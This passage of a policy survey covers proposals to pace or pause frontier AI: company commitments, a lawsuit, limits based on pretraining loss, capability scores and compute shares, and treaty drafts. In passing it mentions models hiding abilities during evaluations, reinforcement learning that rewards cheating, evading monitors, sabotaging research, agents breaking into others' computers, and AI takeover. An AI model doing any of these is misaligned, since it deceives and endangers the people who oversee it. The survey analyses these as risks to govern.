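He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models are far more informative, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but the 2023 signatories also wanted time for legislators to set up regulators and write liability rules, work that didn't require a more capable model to study.

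Amodei proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei says the second would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

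Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's position within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). The Straits Times described what Altman supported as a voluntary slowdown. Axios reported that he had already said on a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

### How pacing differs from a pause

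Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

| | PauseAI's proposal | Stop the AI Race's pledge | Pacing, in Amodei's essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training of the most powerful general AI | Frontier AI development at every company | Training continues, but particular models may wait |
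| Trigger | A treaty, with countries urged to start now | Every other lab pausing | Safeguards that lag behind capabilities |
| End | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | Not specified | Adequate safeguards for the model in question |

The most important difference between a pause and pacing is scope. Under a pause, the most capable models would stay roughly as they are, while under pacing they would keep improving, and Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast".

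The two ideas overlap in the law Amodei now wants. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that he also wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a block would be a "pause if" for the company affected. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

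### What the companies have done since

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have internal teams and outside auditors check those controls, and to put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of these measures limits the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

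For Google, Meta and xAI, the accord is the main commitment from that autumn. OpenAI had paused its own model training before the September essays, but because of an accident: Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to do so. Five weeks after Axios reported this, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company has also said it is working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

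Anthropic has gone further. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period, during which it won't use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first.

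Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Both could be right, because Anthropic could lose much of its lead without the field slowing much. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, and its rivals keep training.

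Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the waiting period is more useful. He predicts that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research, this would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that rules on how companies use a finished model could matter more than a single late start to training.

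### Team Human's call for a slowdown

Team Human, a group of online video creators, is the popular campaign closest to the industry's new language. It asks the public to sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* argues that governments must act because "no one can stop alone". It cites as evidence the company heads' September statements and the July letter, which more than 1,300 employees had signed by then.

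Team Human's plan is much stricter than pacing as Amodei describes it. Governments would track AI chips and restrict how and when companies build new AI, the United States and China would agree to slow down together, and an agency like the IAEA would check compliance. Team Human also backs the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, so its "slowdown" includes a ban that could be lifted if a condition were met.

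The creators say they have more than 300 million subscribers in total, including 83 million for the engineer Mark Rober, who has the most. The total counts people more than once if they follow several channels, and subscribers don't necessarily endorse the statement. But the creators give the idea of a slowdown an audience that earlier open letters never had.

### Welcome and suspicion

Some people who want a pause have welcomed the companies' change of language. Lifland commends Amodei for publishing his views and supports his proposals for risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. He would still rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He also prefers limits on research compute to Amodei's capability thresholds.

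In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should stay liable for the harm they cause. He is less impressed by Amodei's "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and so pressures its rivals to copy them. He objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which draws its rivals into that race.

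Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Trent says the word "frontier" in Amodei's appeal "functions like a moat", protecting the leading companies from competition. A slowdown that held every company back equally would preserve the current ranking. That motive explains an industry-wide slowdown better than Anthropic's own delay, which gives rivals time to catch up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now spend its computing power on later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators might be able to settle the question if Anthropic lets them publish what they see.

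Critics have firmer evidence in the companies' lobbying. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, noted that OpenAI had worked to weaken or stop plans for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* makes a similar complaint about a different letter, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The consumer group accuses them of fighting to weaken or block safeguards at the same time.

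Campaigners also distrust new promises because companies have weakened older ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. In 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Its new policy provides for a delay only if the company thinks that it is the leader and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

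Critics called Anthropic's change a broken promise. Strictly speaking, the company rewrote the promise before it had to keep it, but a commitment that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives the public little protection. The two revisions also made each company's restraint depend on its competitors' actions. Stop the AI Race's pledge also depends on competitors, but it publicly commits a company to stop when they do.

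### The lawsuit in California

Four nonprofits have asked a court to order a freeze that the companies won't adopt voluntarily. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Irreplaceable's education fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. Former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin represents the nonprofits. The Alliance supports the court-ordered freeze although it had not endorsed Sanders's proposed ban.

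The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A practice is usually "unlawful" under this statute because it breaks another law. The plaintiffs should find that easier to argue about agents that broke into other organisations' computers than about the development of AGI, which no American statute expressly forbids. They can argue that a practice is "unfair" without showing that it broke another law, but judges often weigh the harm against the benefits, and the companies would have many arguments about the benefits.

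Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they mostly concern future systems, and predicting a disaster isn't illegal. If using executives' warnings against their companies works, executives may also become less candid.

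The plaintiffs want a court injunction freezing development of the most advanced models. Because it would bind all the defendants at once, none would have to pause first or trust the others' promises, and they wouldn't need an agreement that might break antitrust law. Developers outside the case, including those in China, could continue.

The suit could fail before a judge considers any of this. Private parties can sue under the statute only if they lost money or property because of the practice, although California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time spent responding to a threat to its mission. Judges can also decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and a case about halting frontier AI might well be one. As of the day after the nonprofits filed the suit, no court had ruled on their claims and no defendant had filed a response.

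## Limits based on capability, training loss or share of compute

A limit on training compute can miss a capable model that took little compute to train. During 2026, researchers and AI companies proposed limits based on other measures: a model's test scores, its pretraining loss, the share of a company's compute that goes into building better models, or how much risk outside assessors think the company is taking. Most of them want to slow AI development, but legislators could use the same measures for a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that a pause would probably be a blunder and that pacing is more promising, but complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. He expects policymakers to choose a flawed mechanism unless somebody develops a better one first.

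### Capability scores

The most direct limit is a cap on a model's test scores. PauseAI tried this in 2025 with a single exam, MMLU, but developers can train for one exam, and it stops distinguishing between models once most of them do well. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Its statisticians estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so they can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

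*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, recommends that the US government learn to measure frontier capabilities with an index of this kind. The index would include some private benchmarks, which are harder to train for. Outside testers would also examine models that companies use only internally. The government would use the scores mainly to check whether other limits were working, and would tighten those limits if capabilities still grew too fast.

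Using a score as the limit itself is harder because the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a confidence range of about 151.5 to 158.4. If the limit were 155, regulators couldn't be sure whether the model was above it. The range is wider than the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3 on Anthropic's version of the index, so this is a serious problem for a rule that could halt a company's main product. The rule would have to specify whether the central estimate or the top of the range counts.

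As with other capability tests, regulators would mostly get the result after training, and it could be too low if the developer held back the model's abilities. A model with a mediocre average score could also still be dangerously good at one task, such as hacking.

### Pretraining loss

Regulators could catch some models earlier by measuring pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. At each point in a passage it hasn't seen before, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A model that always gave the correct token a 40% chance would have a loss of about 0.92, compared with 0.69 at 50%.

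Developers can watch the loss fall during a training run and stop before it crosses a limit. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use loss to set shared safety standards. He proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This would be a "pause if" with a release condition for a company that reached such a limit, though the company could keep improving its models in other ways.

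Pachocki gives GPT-4 a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. A loss limit set in that range might apply soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

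These rates come from one company's models, tested on a small set of data from its own codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the method of measurement explains the graph's shape. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, but he points out a bigger problem for a limit based on loss. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. If the 2023 open letter had defined "more powerful than GPT-4" by pretraining loss, OpenAI could have built most of its later models with little trouble.

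Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. His most striking evidence is that models with the same loss can have very different abilities. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures below, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

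| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic saw the same mismatch between loss and capability in its own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

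*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes, in its account of Anthropic's reply, that a cap would also give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. For example, such training can reward a model for cheating. Companies could meanwhile keep looking for better pretraining methods and use them all at once when the cap was lifted.

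Pachocki had already acknowledged four problems: comparing different companies' losses, connecting loss to tests that people can act on, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go. The first seems the easiest to fix. Companies test their models on their own data and split text into tokens differently, so their losses aren't comparable. An independent body could write a shared test, keep it secret and measure loss per character instead of per token.

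Deciding where to set the limit would be harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. If he is right, whoever set a limit at 0.70 would be guessing what a model at 0.71 could do.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a loss limit would be better than nothing, but warn that a developer could make a capable model look worse at predicting text than it is. Auditors would have to read the training code, inspect the data and try to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would be hard to judge even if nobody meant to cheat, for example if a company switched to a different training objective. Pachocki's proposal doesn't name anyone to settle such disputes.

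Their more fundamental worry is that reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn an already existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. A loss limit would then come too late to prevent this, and that system could probably help build even more capable models without crossing the limit.

Kaplan instead proposes measuring three things: the finished model's capabilities, using something like the Epoch index; whether it can evade the systems that monitor it; and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors embedded in the companies would check the results. These measures would cover reinforcement learning, and the evasion test is closer to the danger that worries most pause campaigners. But companies would still have to agree on a limit for each measure, and they would learn the first two results only after training a model.

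### Shares of compute

A company can't build a better model without using compute for training and experiments, so another approach is to limit how much of its compute it uses this way. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues set out four options for the US government, from the simplest to the most difficult:

- A temporary stop on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
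- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish.
- A delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. Their best guess is nine months after the end of training.
- A ceiling on the risk each company takes, for example less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

They would choose the second or the third option, but not both. They think the US government could, with little preparation, require companies to slow down today, though more preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective.

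The minimum shares would leave companies only 5% of their compute for everything else, including training, which would be a drastic change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a single AI lab, cites one frontier lab's accounts, in which at most 27% of compute spending went to serving paying customers. To use 70% of its compute for customers, that lab would have to more than double their share. It might well find the customers, since Anthropic has told investors that demand for compute usually exceeds what it has. But chips and data centres chosen for training may be poorly suited to serving customers.

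A minimum share of compute for safety research wouldn't necessarily slow capability research on its own, because a company could take the compute from its customers instead. In Gan's model, this can still make AI safer. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving some compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51% without delaying any new capability. These probabilities are assumptions rather than forecasts, and a 51% chance of catastrophe is still terrible. The remaining risk shows why Lifland and colleagues pair the safety minimum with one for customers, which prevents a company from protecting its capability research at customers' expense.

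### How a company would disclose its compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how outsiders could check these shares. A company would first log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours it took, who ran it, and which code, data or model it used. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, then use AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs were capability work. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them.

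Their invented example shows how an AI company might use its compute before and after a slowdown:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that also feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen count customer work that feeds training as capability work, so the total for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%.

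Each report would also describe about 30 projects that the company didn't count as capability work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a company had mislabelled 10% of this compute, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled only 2%, the chance would be about 45%. A reader would still have to recognise the project as capability work from its description, and a dishonest company would word the description to hide this.

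Dean and Larsen admit that the basic scheme isn't secure enough to verify a slowdown. A company could hide work from the logs, use computers outside its own data centres or mislabel its projects. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities could be using 21%.

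Companies already have some of the information they would need to comply with such limits. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute and a plan for outside evaluators to monitor the figures. But a company can easily withdraw a voluntary disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the disclosures first under California's SB 53 and later in financial reports, where executives could face serious penalties for lying.

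### What counts as capability work

The scheme depends on separating capability work from everything else. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This includes training, algorithm experiments, data preparation, and running AI models inside the company to help with any of these.

Some research clearly advances both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, began partly as a way to make AI follow human intentions. It also helped turn raw language models into ChatGPT. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, a company would have to count this research against its capability limit, so a tight limit would also restrict some of the safety research that campaigners want.

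In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) give three requirements for a good definition. Limiting the activities it covers must substantially slow AI progress. This must remain true when companies try to relabel their work. The definition must also be simple enough for reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to apply it. Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they mostly ignore activities that take very little compute.

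Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute for safety, and because public access to models spreads power and shows people what the models can do. If the boundary between capability work and other work proved too hard to judge, they would consider removing the exemptions for narrowly defined safety research or product development. That would make the rule easier to enforce but give companies less freedom to do the safety work a slowdown is supposed to allow.

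To get around this problem, Lifland and colleagues propose letting a company count a project towards its 25% safety minimum only if it publishes the code and results, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then check whether the work was public, not whether it was really about safety. Companies would have little reason to disguise valuable capability research as safety research if their rivals could read it. But any capability advance they did publish would help everyone, including developers not under the limit.

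### How much slower development would be

Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so halving the compute leaves about 71% of the speed. On that assumption, cutting the share of compute for capabilities by 70%, from 66% to 20%, would leave about 55% of the speed. Even a cut to 5%, the share left over under Lifland and colleagues' minimums, would leave more than a quarter.

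A limit set as a share of compute also allows more research as a company buys more chips. In Gan's scenario, total compute doubles every six months, so a company that cut its capability share from 66% to 20% would regain its original capability compute in about ten months. Its research would still be slower than if it had kept the larger share, but regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to prevent its capability compute from growing.

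In the AI Futures Project's blog version of the scheme, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add one year before the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself. They say a one-year delay is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to set up a longer-lasting agreement, such as MIRI's.

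A nine-month delay before a model could work on AI research would slow development without stopping companies from training new models. They would have to rely on people and older models to improve them. The delay would be at least three times as long as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, and about twenty times as long as Anthropic's 14-day trial. It would also give evaluators time to find out whether a model might sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. But the delay would achieve less once a nine-month-old model could do most of the research by itself. Auditors would also have to tell whether employees were using a new model for AI research or for ordinary programming.

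### A ceiling on risk

Scores, losses and shares are indirect measures of risk. Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule would limit risk directly, with several independent assessors judging how much risk each company is taking. A company could then move faster when it had strong evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose a safer algorithm, even one that was ten times less efficient. They acknowledge that these judgements would be subjective, which would make the rule more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

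The example ceiling of a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month is permissive. A company that stayed just below it for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing such a catastrophe. If five companies did the same and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be about 45%. The ceiling allows each company more than a thousand times the risk allowed by the US goal for reactor core damage, which is a far less serious accident.

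The ceiling might therefore not slow companies at all. An assessor who put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, the lower bound of Evan Hubinger's estimate, would see an average risk of less than 0.1% a month and could let every company continue. In Gan's more dangerous scenario, with a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months, the average risk is about 7% a month, and companies would have to stop or make large changes. Experts disagree so much that the same rule could let every company continue or stop them all, depending on who is chosen as an assessor. A much lower ceiling would be easier to justify, but assessors would find it even harder to tell whether a company was below it.

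### A stop or only a slowdown

Only the first of Lifland and colleagues' options would stop training as soon as it took effect. A company that had to use all its compute for customers couldn't train anything, though its researchers could still think of better algorithms to use later. Limits on capability or training loss could also stop part of development once a company reached them, but minimum compute shares and a nine-month delay would only slow it down. Lifland and colleagues see the full stop as lasting only until the government has rules under which training can safely resume.

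The main pause groups haven't built their demands around training loss or shares of compute. PauseAI combines a compute threshold with a capability test, and MIRI relies mostly on compute, although it would prefer to limit capabilities. Limiting capability research to 20% of compute wouldn't satisfy either group, because companies could keep training more powerful models. It wouldn't satisfy Stop AI either, which also wants existing models destroyed. Irreplaceable might find a share more useful, to put a number on the "slowdown" it plans to ask for in 2028.

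Stop the AI Race could also use the disclosures without accepting a slowdown as its goal. Its pledge doesn't define "frontier AI development", so the companies could define a pause as using no compute for capability work, and an auditor could check each company's logs. Each company would then risk less by pausing, because it would be more likely to find out if a rival was still training. Auditors could check logs only where they had access, so companies would also need some way to check rivals in other countries.

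## What a treaty would contain

An auditor can read a foreign company's logs only if that company's government allows it, so a halt or slowdown in more than one country would probably need a treaty. MIRI has published the most detailed draft, which Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025, partly to show how the prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's statement could work. They call its numbers best guesses and expect governments to spread its fifteen articles over several agreements.

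### Who would be in charge

Under Article I, each member would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from building it. Members would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, efforts to stop countries outside the agreement from building it. Nobody knows which step would be the last one before superintelligence, so members would have to prevent any work that brings it materially closer.

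Article II defines superintelligence as an AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, which is the weakness Katalina identified in outcome-based definitions. The drafters avoid most of this problem by having members presume that any developer who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would then only have to show that the training run was too large. The drawback is that a company with an oversized weather model would be in the same legal position as one that was trying to build superintelligence.

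Article III gives most of the power to an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. They would fund the agreement and decide by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work of tracking chips, supervising training and deciding which research to forbid. Other countries could join the agreement, but would need the council's consent to get a council seat. If France or India joined without one, Article XIV would let the council change the rules they had to follow at any time, without their approval. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by saying that the United States and China already lead in AI and that a small council can change the rules faster.

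Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China regards it as part of its own territory. The drafters suggest that Taiwan follow the rules through a separate arrangement, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

The need for consensus also weakens enforcement against the United States and China, the two most important members. Article X lets any member request an inspection of a suspicious site, up to 20 times a year in each country. The council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and the host then has to let the inspectors in within 24 hours. Either the United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own site, or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft encourages, and decide for itself what to do about a suspected violation by the other.

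### What members would have to do

Article IV would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for supervised runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. This rule would apply in every member country, so a Brazilian university could need American and Chinese approval to train a medium-sized model. The technical body could also pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities.

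Article V gives members 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, and bring it into a declared site. Private owners could keep their chips. Most large data centres would stay where they are and be monitored, while a small company might have to move its chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. The timetable in the appendix doesn't quite fit the deadline, because Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of about 16 only in the second year.

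Article VI extends the controls to chip factories. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap annual production so that no country built up a stockpile and then left the treaty. Under Article VII, owners would have to switch off their chips unless inspectors could tell that nobody was using them for forbidden training.

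Members could sell AI chips to one another with few restrictions but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. They would also need permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues describe continued access to AI chips as a reward for joining. A small country with no AI industry might see the wider controls as a punishment for staying out.

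### Changing the rules, leaving and ending the halt

The technical body would test the medium-sized models trained under its supervision and use the results to propose new compute thresholds, which the council could veto. The director's emergency power to change a threshold for 30 days would also apply to how large a cluster can be without being monitored and which research is forbidden. All members would meet every three years to review how the agreement was working.

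A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice and handing over or disabling all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A country that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would be unlikely to give these up, so the clause would mainly give the remaining members a year's warning and a justification for acting if the country kept its chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres.

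The agreement has no end date, and its articles contain no test for lifting the halt. The accompanying paper suggests several conditions for lifting it. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems, and experts would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to develop the technology. But the council would not have to lift the halt even if all these conditions were met, and either the United States or China could keep it in place by refusing to amend the agreement.

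The drafters think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. World leaders could still decide to end it early.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments aren't ready to sign, so they sketch a hypothetical route in six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
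2. They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about important AI systems each year, and warn each other about major training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

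The last stage distinguishes MIRI's halt from the permanent ban that Stop AI wants. This route's weakness is that frontier training continues through at least the first two stages. The drafters want governments to stop early but give no dates for any stage.

### Three other designs

The 2023 treaty Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil is shorter and much looser. It would take effect 60 days after any two countries ratified it, so it could come into force without the United States or China. Members would report their large concentrations of AI hardware, set up a hotline between leaders, and practise shutting down a dangerous training run. But they would promise only to negotiate in good faith about inspections and an enforcement agency. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

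But Miotti's treaty is stricter on existing models than MIRI's draft, which leaves them in use. Miotti's treaty forbids possessing or using any system above 10^24 FLOP, as well as developing one. Its members would have to shut down most leading chatbots and find a way to remove published models from private computers.

A separate open letter, the AI Treaty letter, asks governments worldwide for compute thresholds that fall as algorithms improve, a commission to monitor compliance, a joint safety laboratory, and access to safe models through APIs, which let customers use a model over the internet without having a copy of it. The laboratory would be modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, and would pool the world's resources for safety research and safe AI development. The letter sets out goals for negotiators and has no rules on voting, withdrawal or ending the limits.

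The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A, recommends a managed slowdown. It tells a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. "We're not exactly de-growthers," the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its development so the world is ready.

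Plan A starts much like MIRI's agreement. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, the two countries would take joint control of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both could audit. But in the early 2030s, companies would start training more capable models again, under a limit that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause when AIs were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. The plan's largest training runs in 2035 would use 100 million times as much compute as MIRI's limit allows.

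In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say that countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain would join later, and that each would regulate its own companies. The pause could continue indefinitely if researchers hadn't solved alignment, so it is a "pause until", and 2040 is a hoped-for date.

| | MIRI draft | Miotti's treaty | AI Treaty letter | Plan A |
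|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US and China lead; others join | Any countries, starting with two | Governments worldwide | US and China, then others |
| Limit | Halt on large training runs and related research | Ban above a compute cap, and on AGI and superintelligence | Compute thresholds that fall over time | Capability ceiling that rises, then a pause |
| Exemptions | Safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | None listed | Not specified | Companies train under the ceiling |
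| Joint project | Only as the halt ends | Future agency studies powerful AI | Safety laboratory | None needed; companies publish their research |
| Existing models | Stay in use | Banned if above the cap | Available if judged safe | Stay in use and improve |
| End | When the council agrees | When the agency can build superintelligence safely | Not specified | About 2040, or later if alignment is unsolved |

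### A full halt or a managed slowdown

Plan A's supporters worry that a long halt would collapse. Astral Codex Ten points out that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. A secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss could become dangerous after about a decade, and better chips and algorithms would make illegal training easier every year. The supporters therefore argue that governments should use the time to make AI safe before the agreement fails.

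MIRI's draft tries to stop chips and algorithms from improving, which would make a halt of several decades more realistic. How long the halt could last therefore depends heavily on the draft's research restrictions. Plan A avoids the strictest of these restrictions, but it depends on researchers solving alignment within about ten years, with help from AIs that may not be fully trustworthy.

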